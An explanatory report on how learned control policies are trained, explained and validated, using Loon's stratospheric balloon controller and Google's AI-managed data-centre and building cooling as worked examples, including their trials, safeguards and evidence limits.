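# Validating and trusting learned controllers for balloons, vehicles and robots

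## What a learned control policy is and why it resists explanation

A learned controller is a program that steers a physical system, such as a balloon, a car, an aircraft or a robot arm, using a rule produced by training rather than written by engineers. The rule is usually a neural network, a large arithmetic formula whose constants are adjusted during training until its outputs score well. Loon, an Alphabet company whose balloons relayed internet connections from the stratosphere, put such a controller into regular service, and developers of cars and robots also train them. Engineers can often show that a learned controller performs well in the conditions they tried, but explaining why it acts as it does is much harder. This is a practical problem for the people who must approve a controller, operate it or investigate its accidents.

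### A balloon with three choices

Every controller runs a loop. Sensors measure the system and its surroundings, the controller picks an action, the action changes the physical situation, and the sensors measure again. The *policy* is the function the controller uses to pick an action from the sensor readings. In the notation of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), a deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy assigns each action a probability given the state, π(a|s). When the sensors capture only part of the state, the policy has to work from that part, called the *observation*. For example, *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Loon's technology chief Candido, explains that the company's balloon operators had direct wind measurements only from each balloon's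 position and its wake, and relied on imperfect forecasts for the rest.

Take a much simplified balloon. It drifts with the wind, it can go up, go down or stay, and its job is to remain within 50 km of a ground station. Each minute its controller receives five numbers: the speed at which the wind would carry the balloon towards the station at its present height, one layer up and one layer down, plus its battery charge and its distance from the station. An engineer might write this policy:

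- if the charge is below 20 per cent, stay;
- otherwise, if the distance is under 50 km, stay;
- otherwise, head for the layer whose wind carries the balloon fastest towards the station.

A learned policy for the same balloon takes the same five numbers and returns three scores, one per action, and the balloon carries out the action with the highest score. A small network might have two hidden layers of 64 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Such a network has 4,739 adjustable numbers, compared with two thresholds in the engineer's rule. Training does not require any one of these numbers to represent "battery low".

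Engineers accept this trade-off because good rules are hard to write by hand. With three options a minute, an hour of flight allows 3⁶⁰ different sequences, roughly 4 × 10²⁸, and the winds that determine which is best are uncertain. According to Candido, searching through these sequences gives inferior plans even after heavy pruning. Training does most of the computing before launch, so the controller only has to evaluate the network once a minute in flight, which takes little computing.

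In *reinforcement learning*, a training program lets the policy act, scores the outcome and adjusts the weights so that actions with better results become more likely. The score is the *reward*. For the balloon it might be one point for each minute within 50 km, less a tenth of a point for each change of height. One common method, Q-learning, maintains an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the balloon takes action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

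Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the next state, α the size of the correction and γ a discount on later rewards; the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the estimate for "up" is 10, the balloon earns 1 point, the best estimate in the next state is 12, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so the estimate moves from 10 to 10.18. When a network supplies the estimates, the training program shifts the weights to produce a similar correction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished network outputs a forecast of points for each action, but the training program never stored a reason for any of these forecasts.

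An untrained policy would make most of its mistakes early, and mistakes with a real balloon are expensive, so this practice usually takes place in a *simulator*, a program that computes where the balloon would drift next and how much charge it would have left. The policy may then do worse in the real sky than in the simulator, a difference engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap.

*Imitation learning* trains the policy to copy recorded actions, such as those of human drivers, without using a reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to fit the network to recorded situations paired with the actions taken in them.

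Either method can produce an *end-to-end policy*, one trained model that goes from sensor input to a path or to control commands. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that turns camera images directly into acceleration and changes of course. The balloon's five inputs have names, but a single pixel means nothing by itself, so with an end-to-end policy it is awkward even to ask which input mattered.

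### Three different requests for an explanation

Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as intelligible information that gives all or part of a reason for an outcome. People who ask for an explanation of a policy may want any of three things, and an answer to one can be useless for another.

They may want to know which internal quantities the network computes from wind, charge and distance, and how it combines them into three scores. Finding this out is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks.

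People may want an explanation of a single action. For example, they may ask why a balloon went down at 03:10 instead of staying where it was, and what it would have done with the battery at 60 per cent.

Or they may want to know where the policy will fail, meaning which combinations of wind, charge and distance will make the balloon lose its station. Researchers working on explanation have given this question less direct attention. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by what they explain: the whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. Predicting failure is not a separate category, though a good summary of a policy may help someone do it.

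Even the hand-written rule shows how different these are. Suppose that at dusk the balloon is 45 km from the station, with its charge just above 20 per cent and a wind carrying it away at 30 km/h in its present layer. The second line of the rule keeps it in that layer. Ten minutes later it crosses the 50 km line, but by then its charge has fallen below 20 per cent, and the first line keeps it in the same wind until sunrise. Over ten hours, it drifts 300 km. An engineer could know the rule by heart, and give the correct reason for every action in the log, without having foreseen this drift. Conversely, a test team that has run the network through a thousand simulated nights may know exactly when the balloon loses its station and have no idea how the weights cause this.

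A description of the computation is most useful to a designer, who can change the network or its training. An operator needs the reason for the present action and, more urgently, a warning when conditions are approaching those in which the policy fails. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, treats the operator's needs separately in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, 2024). It proposes judging explanations for crews and air traffic controllers by whether they are understandable, relevant, timely, valid and at the right level of abstraction. A map of 4,739 weights would not meet most of these criteria for a flight crew.

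For a regulator, predicting failure matters most. EASA lists several purposes for explanation during development, and one is to help show that a system has no unintended behaviours. That claim covers everything the policy might do within its operating limits, so explaining individual actions cannot establish it, however many are explained. A description of the policy's computation would help a regulator if it were complete enough to support such a claim.

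An accident investigator starts with one event and has to find its cause. Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no eyewitness. The vehicle's observations, and the road rules and signs it acted on, then become important clues. EASA therefore wants recordings that let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify unexpected behaviour. Because an official safety investigation aims to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, the investigator will eventually also need to predict whether the rest of the fleet will behave the same way.

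### Why anyone can read the weights and still not understand the behaviour

Anyone with the balloon network's file can print all 4,739 numbers and use a calculator to reproduce every choice the balloon makes. The network is still hard to explain because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

A learned control policy is hard to explain partly because of how its network stores what it has learned. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network computes and uses, such as "strong outward wind with little charge left". A network may spread one feature over many units, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated features. One proposed cause is superposition, which the theory review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a network representing more features than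 it has dimensions.

For example, suppose two units serve as the horizontal and vertical axes, and three features are arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two arrows is −0.5. If only one feature is present, reading along its arrow gives 1 and reading along the others gives −0.5, which the network can discard as negative, so two units carry three features without loss. If two features are present together, each reads 0.5, half its true value. The scheme therefore works as long as the features seldom coincide. An engineer who inspects only the horizontal unit will find that it responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the others, and doesn't correspond to any single one.

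In a real network, the features also come without labels, and researchers have to estimate them from the weights or the units' activity. Much of this work concerns language models. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers, the architecture behind those models, among the field's open problems, so it is uncertain how much of this work applies to a small control network.

A complete account of the features would still leave out what happens over time. A controller's actions change its later inputs, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph. Suppose a car's policy adds 1 cm of sideways error at every step. If the car and the policy together shrink any existing offset by a tenth per step, the offset never exceeds 10 cm. If they enlarge it by a tenth instead, the car is about 11.6 m off course after 50 steps. The error added per step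 is the same in both cases, so a test on recorded driving that measured only this error would not distinguish them. In practice the second car does even worse, because it soon reaches situations that the human driver's recordings never covered.

Errors have compounded in this way since the start of imitation learning, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) dates to Pomerleau's work of 1988. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that this can happen even when disturbances to the system die away by themselves and the expert's behaviour is smooth and deterministic. They constructed cases where any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its errors on the expert's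 data. The proof uses a pair of systems that the demonstrations cannot distinguish. No policy can imitate the expert well and also keep both systems stable, whatever algorithm trained it. In their simulation of such a system, sending no control signal did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end.

These are worst cases. Simchowitz and colleagues show that simple behaviour cloning keeps the error small when the demonstrations cover a sufficiently wide range of situations, and that more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid the error growth in their worst-case example. The standard remedy is DAgger, described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). Engineers run the learned policy, ask the expert for the correct action in the states it actually reached, add those answers to the training data and train again.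 Earlier theory also limits the growth of the error to a polynomial in the number of steps when actions are discrete, like the balloon's three options, but this limit does not cover continuous actions such as the car's steering angle.

The environment also makes a learned controller's behaviour hard to explain. Simchowitz and colleagues model a system's path as depending on the policy, the dynamics of the world and the distribution of starting states. The network's weights contain only the policy. Two balloons with identical networks will behave quite differently over Peru and over the Pacific because the winds differ, and even a thorough study of the network cannot reveal those winds. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, a study of European vehicle regulation, Eriksson (2026) treats this as a distinct form of opacity, because some behaviour emerges only from interaction with an open physical environment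 and nobody can fully inspect it in a laboratory.

### Meeting the specification and suiting the use

Engineers check a controller in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Verification* establishes whether it meets its specification, and *validation* whether it is fit for its real use. EASA gives the usual mnemonic: "Did we build the item right?" for verification and "Did we build the right item?" for validation. (Specialists in computer modelling use the words a little differently. For them verification concerns the mathematical correctness of a model, and validation its agreement with measured data.)

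Suppose the balloon's specification includes the rule "never change height when the charge is below 20 per cent". It may well be possible to prove mathematically that a network of 4,739 numbers follows this rule for every possible input. Such a proof would be strong verification, but it would not show that 20 per cent is the right threshold. The balloon that drifted 300 km overnight did so partly because it followed this rule perfectly.

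Learned controllers make both checks harder, starting with verification, because their specifications are incomplete. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learned from data. A reward function specifies only what its designer thought to score, and the balloon's reward does not account for other aircraft. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) identifies the same gap from the regulator's side. Certification has to show that a system does what people want and does not do what they don't want, but people tend not to write down prohibitions that any human operator would find obvious.

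If a learned policy can't be fully explained, anyone validating it has to decide what other evidence is enough, and for which uses. EU Regulation 2022/1426 gives a partial answer for road vehicles. As Eriksson analyses it, the regulation restricts the conditions in which an automated driving system may operate, relies on tests of the whole system's behaviour in set scenarios without examining how its components work, and moves part of the scrutiny to public roads and to the period after sale. He concludes that the uncertainty is never resolved before approval. The published research would not resolve it either. For end-to-end driving, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence consists mostly of benchmark results, with formal guarantees far less developed, and predicts that practical systems will need additional mechanisms to monitor or constrain the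 learned planner while it runs.

How much evidence is enough depends on the use. EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system, and would exempt some software tools from qualification if someone independently checks all their output. Its guidance for systems that act with little or no human intervention is still a draft. EASA (2026) first extended its concept paper to reinforcement learning and to such advanced automation in June 2026, and took comments until 12 August. A supervisor watching the simplified balloon has minutes or hours to notice and correct a bad choice, so a long record of good station-keeping may be nearly all the evidence needed. A passenger in a car at motorway speed does not have that time, and an equally long record would not show whether the policy will fail at the next unfamiliar junction.

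## A complete example: the Loon balloon controller

Loon's balloons floated about 20 km above the ground, roughly twice as high as airliners, and each carried equipment that did the job of a mobile phone mast. Like the simplified balloon, a real one could only go up, go down or stay at the same height. In July 2019 Loon began testing a trained network in place of the hand-written controller that kept balloons near a chosen point, and by December 2020 the network was steering balloons that served customers. Loon closed in 2021, but its engineers had published enough about the design, trials and safeguards for outsiders to examine why they trusted the network.

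### Staying within 50 km

The controller's task was to keep a balloon within 50 km of a fixed point on the ground. An electric pump forced air into the balloon to make it heavier and bring it down, and releasing the air made it rise without using power. Moving through the full range of heights took two to four hours, according to *Loon Library*, the company's engineering record (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021). The pump used considerable power and drew on the same solar panels and battery as the phone equipment, so every unnecessary descent left less energy for serving customers.

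Loon's engineers scored a controller by TWR50 ("time within a radius of 50 km"), the share of flight time its balloon spent in range. Only horizontal distance counts, according to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator that Google researchers later released. One percentage point equals 14.4 minutes a day.

The score is easy to compute, but a balloon 51 km away counts the same as one 500 km away, although the first may be back within the hour and the second may take days. The score also doesn't measure phone service. Alexander and colleagues put the radius of a balloon's coverage at 30 km, so a balloon 45 km from its point gets the full score even though people at that point probably get no signal from it.

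The winds also limit what any controller can achieve. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites simulations by Brown and colleagues in which success rates differed significantly by season and region. A score of 60 per cent might be poor in one season and region but excellent in another, so comparing two controllers by TWR50 makes sense only if they flew in similar winds.

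### StationSeeker, the hand-written predecessor

For years, a family of algorithms called Seeker controlled almost all of Loon's automated flight. One of them, StationSeeker, kept balloons near a point and was the controller the network had to outperform. Loon also used programs that searched possible sequences of moves. These treated the wind forecast as certain and tended to choose routes that a small change in the wind would spoil.

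Seeker did not plan ahead in this way. Whenever new wind data arrived, it gave each reachable height a score, called its promise, and sent the balloon to the height with the highest one. Leaving out some smaller terms, the promise of height x was roughly

V(x) ≈ k [1 − C(x)] + C(x) G(x)

G(x) estimates how useful the wind at that height would be, on a scale from about 0 to 1. C(x) is the confidence in that estimate, also from 0 to 1, and is high where this balloon or a neighbour has recently measured the wind. The constant k sets the value of exploring a height where the wind is unknown.

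Suppose k is 0.5. The balloon has just measured the wind at its present height, and the wind's usefulness is 0.4, so the promise there is 0.4. Higher up, the forecast usefulness is 0.3, with a confidence of only 0.1. The promise there is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48, so the balloon climbs and measures the wind on the way. If the usefulness at its present height had been 0.6, the balloon would have stayed.

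Far from the target, G was high for winds blowing towards it. Very close to the target, G was high for slow winds in any direction. At distances in between, the algorithm blended the two. Engineers later added a penalty for large changes in height and replaced the target point with a target region.

Anyone with the wind estimates and the constants could recompute a StationSeeker decision by hand, so its individual actions are easy to explain. Its flight patterns are harder to explain. Balloons often overshot the target, turned back and traced a figure of eight, although nothing in the formula describes that path. Alexander and colleagues call StationSeeker's flight behaviour "emergent", and the engineers learned it by watching balloons fly.

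Loon had reasons beyond performance for replacing StationSeeker. It was adding new balloon types, countries and kinds of service, and each combination might need its own tuned controller. Candido, who had spent years tuning the old system, writes that its complexity already made the engineers' heads hurt. They hoped to retrain a network for each new case instead of rewriting the rules.

### Training the replacement

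Loon and Google AI's team in Montréal collaborated on the project, named Sleepwalk. At first they aimed only to build a network that could replace StationSeeker and perform equally well.

*Systems and Methods for Navigating Aerial Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a Loon patent application, describes the training loop. A simulator flies a balloon, at first with random actions. At each step it records the action, the reward and the situation, including battery charge, wind, the sun's elevation, and the distance and direction to the target. These records go into a large store. A learning program draws a few dozen at random, uses them to adjust the network's weights, and returns the new policy to the simulator for more flights. Random sampling matters because consecutive minutes of one flight are nearly identical, and a network trained on them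 in order would keep adjusting to whatever had just happened.

The objective was to keep the balloon within a given radius of its target for as long as possible. The patent application also describes options for including energy use, wear on the vehicle or bad weather in the reward, and for varying how steeply the reward changes. It does not specify the reward used to train the controller that flew.

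The learning algorithm was a form of Q-learning called quantile regression. Ordinary Q-learning estimates only an average for each action. Suppose that going up earns 10 points on four nights out of five and nothing on the fifth, while staying always earns 8. Both averages are 8, yet one of these actions loses the balloon every fifth night. Quantile regression keeps several estimates for each action, spread from poor outcomes to good ones. For the level τ, the training program corrects the estimate θ after each step like this:

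- if the observed target is above θ, raise θ by ατ;
- if it is below θ, lower θ by α(1 − τ).

The target and α mean the same as in ordinary Q-learning. With τ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each result above the estimate raises it by 0.09 and each result below lowers it by 0.01, so the estimate settles where nine results in ten fall below it. In the standard algorithm the controller still picks the action with the highest average, so estimating the bad fifth night does not by itself make it more cautious.

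Wind was the hardest thing to simulate well. The team had decades of reconstructed global winds to draw on, but a balloon in flight has only an imperfect forecast and a few measurements. Osprey, in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, an outside commentary published alongside the team's 2020 paper in *Nature*, explains that the team added random noise to the wind data so that training covered a range of plausible winds. A policy will score badly across these variations if it works only when the forecast is exactly right, which is where the search-ahead programs had failed.

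The rest of the simulator combined most of the software that managed Loon's real fleet with a simplified model of the balloon's hardware. Candido says the network trained for tens of millions of simulated flight hours. Even ten million hours is more than 1,100 years, and Loon's real balloons flew almost two million hours in total. The network therefore trained for far longer than any real balloon could have flown, but only in winds and with hardware that the simulator could represent.

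### From simulation to Peru and the Pacific

In simulation, the learned controller stayed in range 55.1 per cent of the time and StationSeeker 40.5 per cent, a difference of about three and a half hours a day. The trade site AI Business quotes both scores from the *Nature* paper right after describing the Pacific flights and doesn't mention that they come from simulation, so a reader could easily mistake them for flight results. The learned controller had also trained in Loon's simulator, so some of its advantage might have come from learning the simulator's quirks.

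In July 2019, Loon first tested whether the advantage would hold in real flight. It flew one balloon over Peru with cannelloni7, an early version of the network, and a second balloon nearby with StationSeeker. The engineers tracked each balloon's distance from a device on the ground that measured phone service. Neither balloon needed human intervention during the test, and the learned controller kept its balloon closer to the device throughout.

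Each controller flew on only one balloon, so luck could explain the result. Two balloons that start a few kilometres apart can meet different winds and end up far apart, whichever controllers they carry. The flight did show that the network could steer a real balloon without any obvious breakdown, which was the main thing the team wanted to know.

A longer trial followed over the equatorial Pacific. For 39 days, a newer network called perciatelli44 steered a group of balloons and tried to keep them within 50 km of one location, flying nearly 3,000 hours in total. Loon deliberately chose a place where StationSeeker was known to do very well. Candido reports that the learned controller kept balloons in range more often and used less power, but he gives no figures for either. He also mentions "learned controller flight path #16" in the *Nature* paper's appendix, which suggests the team divided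 the record into at least 16 paths.

Nearly 3,000 hours in 39 days means about three balloons were in the air at a time, on average. These hours are not independent tests, because a balloon that is out of range at noon will probably still be out at one o'clock, and balloons near the same point on the same day fly in much the same winds. If each spell of good or bad wind lasted three days, the trial would contain only 13 spells, and a controller no better than its rival would still win 10 or more of them nearly one time in 20. A trial of this size can therefore reveal a consistent advantage, but a small or inconsistent one would be hard to distinguish from chance.

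It provides even less evidence about rare failures. If 3,000 independent hours had passed without a serious failure, a true rate of one per 1,000 hours would still be just compatible with the record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, Loon's fleet would have had nearly 2,000 serious failures in the almost two million hours it flew.

Station-keeping needs winds that blow in different directions at different heights, and Osprey points out that above the equator these conditions last only months at a time. During the trial, disturbances from higher latitudes had reached the tropical stratosphere and probably made the task easier. Osprey thinks the system might struggle to do as well elsewhere. These winds would have helped StationSeeker too, so they cast more doubt on the network's absolute performance than on which controller was better. But the trial doesn't show that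 the ranking would be the same over Kenya, let alone at high latitudes.

Loon nevertheless moved the network into regular operations after the Pacific trial. Candido described the transition as quick and smooth, with improvements "on almost every axis". Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* reported in December 2020 that the controller was already steering balloons that provided internet to parts of Kenya. The next step was to use it for the journey from the launch site.

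Alexander and colleagues note that the *Nature* paper dealt only with simple station-keeping, whereas the controllers in service also had to avoid bad weather and restricted airspace. An outsider judging the deployed controllers is therefore relying partly on evidence about a simpler one.

Outsiders can run a version of perciatelli44, which Greaves and Castro (2022) released with StationSeeker and the public simulator in *The Balloon Learning Environment*. This version differs somewhat from the network that flew. According to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it trained for more than a month in Loon's simulator and then for another 14 million steps in the public one. A planner described in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) has since outperformed the released controller.

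### What surrounded the network

The network made a small part of the decisions that kept a balloon useful and safe. A program called Dispatch decided which place each balloon should serve and when. Another, Cartographer, used wind forecasts to draw world maps showing the best direction of travel from any point to a given destination. The steering controller chose each balloon's height, and the network had taken over this job only for balloons already near their targets. Loon had flown prototypes that could also follow Cartographer's maps.

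Candido writes that Loon wrapped the network in a "safety assurance layer" so that it would always drive safely, but he does not describe the layer's rules. Alexander and colleagues describe the wider system in much more detail.

Loon's balloons had to avoid airspace where Loon had no permission to fly or where flying would burden air traffic controllers. Loon's software regularly estimated each balloon's probability of drifting into one of these no-fly zones. If the risk became too high, Dispatch assigned the balloon to AwayNoFly, a separate controller used only to steer it to a place where the risk over the next 12 hours was below 10 per cent. Normal steering then resumed. This is a run-time guard, a separate and simpler mechanism that can override a learned policy. It used the balloon's position and the expected winds, so nobody had to understand the network for it to work.

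However, the guard and the network both depended on wind forecasts, so a bad forecast could cause errors in both at once. Alexander and colleagues say that Loon had an excellent record of avoiding no-fly zones, but warn that poor forecasts meant avoidance was not guaranteed.

Loon treated storms as temporary no-fly zones with a minimum safe height. To set this height, the software added 5,000 feet to the highest cloud top within 100 km. If an index of storm activity exceeded a threshold anywhere in that area, the minimum was at least 60,000 feet. The same zones applied to hand-written and learned controllers. Storms could still form directly beneath a balloon, which could then only climb.

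Loon's software outside the network also helped limit power use. It gave first priority to the core electronics, the satellite link and the system for ending the flight, then to heating for the other electronics and steering away from no-fly zones, and last to the phone service and ordinary steering. It also enforced a minimum battery charge that changed through the night, so that the essential systems would last until the panels produced power again. Even if the network had learned to waste energy on manoeuvres, this limit should have stopped it before the satellite link failed.

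The satellite link was essential because the network ran in data centres rather than on the balloon. A message took minutes to make the round trip. If a balloon lost contact, simple onboard software took over from the learned controller. It held the balloon at its last commanded height, kept the pressure from rising too far and stayed within the last battery limits. After a set period without contact, such as three hours, it began a descent, and it could first steer the balloon away from densely populated areas. Loon could replace the network at any time, but its policy was not to update the balloon's flight electronics after launch, which left little room for error in the fallback software.

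Flight engineers supervised the fleet around the clock. They worked with air traffic control and with the launch and recovery crews, received alerts when something looked abnormal, and could override Dispatch. If a storm grew beneath a balloon, the engineers could drop ballast to make the balloon climb faster.

### What the team could explain

Some of the explanations came from watching flight paths. Candido expected a learned controller to fly more roughly than a hand-designed one, but it flew more smoothly. In the Pacific, StationSeeker headed quickly for the target, often flew past it and had to turn back. The network approached more slowly and drifted inside the circle, which used far less power. Greaves and Castro show the same contrast in a simulated flight, where StationSeeker goes straight to the centre and the wind pushes it out, while perciatelli44 stays in range longer by following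 the edge. This fits the objective, since time at 49 km counts as much towards TWR50 as time at the centre.

They also describe learned controllers that descend in the afternoon to store energy for the night. This makes sense because descending requires the pump, which the sun can power by day, while ascending takes almost no energy. A balloon that is low at dusk can then rise to higher winds at night without draining its battery.

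But an engineer supplied this reason after seeing the descent. A balloon might descend at four in the afternoon because the sun was low and its battery was in a certain state, or because the wind was better below, and the two descents would look the same on a map. Engineers could test the explanation by repeating the simulated afternoon with the same winds but a different battery charge or sun angle. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what produced the action.

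The team's *Nature* paper added three analyses that examined the network's outputs or varied its circumstances. One measured how sensitive the values for each action were to the wind inputs. This can help an engineer who asks why a balloon went down by identifying the winds that mattered to that decision, but it doesn't show how the network combined them. Another presented the distributions of future reward that the network predicted. A wide distribution is a sign that a flight could go well or badly from that point. However, the network learned these predictions in simulation, so they may be wrong in conditions that the simulator represents poorly.

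The remaining analysis compared flights from 125 slight variations of a chosen starting point. Of the three, it comes closest to predicting failure, because it can show whether a small initial difference grows into a large one later. It covers only starts near that point, so it provides little evidence about flights in other seasons or over other oceans.

None of this explained the network's internal computation, and Loon does not appear to have needed such an explanation before putting the controller into service. Candido describes each step as depending on performance. Good simulation scores led to the Peru flight, its success led to the Pacific trial, and the Pacific results led to regular use. Similarly, in the patent application, a server runs each trained network through a fixed set of simulations and stores it as ready for operation if its score reaches a threshold. The balloon's flight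 path also gave the engineers confidence. Candido writes that watching it tack smoothly through a small wind pattern over Peru made it clear to him and a colleague that the method worked.

Loon could accept this evidence partly because the network had little authority. Most of its mistakes would lose some hours of coverage or waste some battery charge, and other software or a flight engineer could handle the more dangerous ones. Candido does not report how often those safeguards took over from the network, so an outsider cannot tell how well it would have done on its own.

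## Setting the task, the limits and the baseline

Evidence like Loon's would not be enough for a controller that acts thousands of times a second on equipment that breaks when control fails. Before the first test, anyone validating a learned controller must therefore settle where it may act, what it may command, how much harm a failure could do, which results would rule it out and which other controller it has to beat. If they wait until the results are in, they can usually find some version of the task at which the policy succeeded.

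### Limits, authority and consequence

*Operating limits* are the stated conditions in which operators may use the controller. In driving they are called the operational design domain, and may cover types of road, speeds and weather. For a balloon, the region and the season matter most. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, found that policies trained in one region, such as the southwestern United States, did significantly worse in another, such as the equator, than policies trained there. The paper's main explanation is that the policies met winds that had never occurred in their training. One of its best policies kept a simulated balloon within 50 km of its target for 75 per cent of the time on average, in tests that used April winds and only forecasts with a reasonable variety of wind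 directions.

A limit is only useful if the operator can check it before handing over control. For example, the operator can check a limit of "April, southwestern United States, wind variety above a set score", but not one of "normal winds".

*Authority* is how directly the policy is allowed to control the system. At the lowest level, it gives advice and a person decides whether to act on it. At the next level, it picks a set point (a target such as a water temperature), and a simpler controller works the valves and motors to reach it. At the highest level, the policy drives the actuators itself, without a simpler controller that can reject or moderate a bad command.

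The *consequence* of a failure depends on how bad it is, how fast it develops and whether anyone can reverse it. The entries below are typical of each kind of system, but a particular design may differ.

| System | What the policy commands | Time between decisions | A bad failure | Can operators reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | Up, down or stay | Minutes | Hours of lost coverage, or drift towards a no-fly zone | Usually, with the next good wind |
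| Cooling plant | Set points, machines on or off | 5 minutes | Overheated servers | Usually, if backup rules take over in time |
| Fusion plasma | Coil voltages | 0.1 milliseconds | The plasma hits the wall | Not within that experiment; a large machine may be damaged |
| Legged robot | Target positions for the joints | About 20 milliseconds | A fall | Often, unless it breaks or lands on someone |
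| Car | A path, or steering and braking | About 0.1 seconds | A collision | No |

A policy that acts more often does not necessarily do more harm when it fails. The plasma policy acts three million times as often as the cooling policy, but on a small research machine a failure may ruin no more than one experiment. A car's policy acts far less often than the plasma policy and can kill someone. Speed mostly determines whether a person can intervene. An operator has time to overrule the cooling policy, but the plasma policy needs an automatic safeguard. A car's passenger may have time to intervene but may not be watching.

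### Google's cooling plants

Google's system for cooling its data centres at first only made recommendations and later took control of the cooling. The first version, built with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used neural networks to predict how changes to the cooling would affect power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy to the energy its computers use. Two further groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating constraints. Google (2016) reported that the system consistently cut cooling energy by 40 per cent in a live data centre. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) explains that managers still decided whether to follow each recommendation from this version.

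*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators complained that carrying out the AI system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google then let the system act directly. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect future energy use, and sent the best permitted action to the data centre.

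Google used eight mechanisms to safeguard this authority. The cloud software discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against constraints written by the operators. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own constraints. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would return smoothly to its ordinary rules. The engineers also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange.

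Gamble and Gao report that savings, measured against the plants' performance before AI control, grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of any change in weather, equipment or computing load, so it is weaker evidence than a trial that alternates between two controllers. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the earlier 40 per cent figure for a lack of peer review and reproducibility.

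Much more is public about a related system, which DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tried in two commercial buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe its core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it generates about 100,000 candidate actions, each a combination of set points and on/off commands that satisfies 59 fixed constraints. A group of neural networks, trained from different random starting weights, then predicts the energy use that would follow each action and the highest or lowest value that certain sensors would reach. For an upper limit u, an action survives only if

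μ + ασ ≤ u

Here μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread between their predictions and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose water must stay below 8 °C and α is 1. The program keeps an action with a predicted peak of 7.6 °C and a spread of 0.3, because the sum is 7.9. It discards an action with the same predicted peak but a spread of 0.6, because the sum is 8.2. Most of the time the program picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty, and occasionally it explores.

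The 59 constraints on actions are guaranteed to hold because the program never considers an action that breaks one. Another 24 constraints apply to later sensor readings and hold only if the networks predict correctly.

Writing the constraints down was a large part of the work. A facility manager could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but had never needed to list every rule in advance in mathematical form. Some combinations of rules left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too, and the engineers had to revise them with Trane. A policy that breaks a badly written limit may therefore be working well.

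Reviewers disagree about what to call Google's own system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the two building trials as reinforcement learning but excludes the data centres because no public primary source rules out predictive control. For validation, the label matters less than the structure. In the building system, the networks only predict, and a separate search chooses under readable constraints, so an engineer can check the constraints without understanding the networks.

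The system still appears to be running. *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025), an analysis for the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute, describes it as in live use, adjusting chillers, pumps and airflow every five minutes and saving up to 30 per cent of cooling energy. Google gave the same figure in 2018, so the analysis adds little about recent performance. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres for 2025, meaning that cooling and other overheads use 9 per cent as much energy as the computers. A further 30 per cent cut in cooling energy would therefore save at most the equivalent of 2.7 per cent of the energy the computers use. The PUE figure doesn't show how much learned control contributed.

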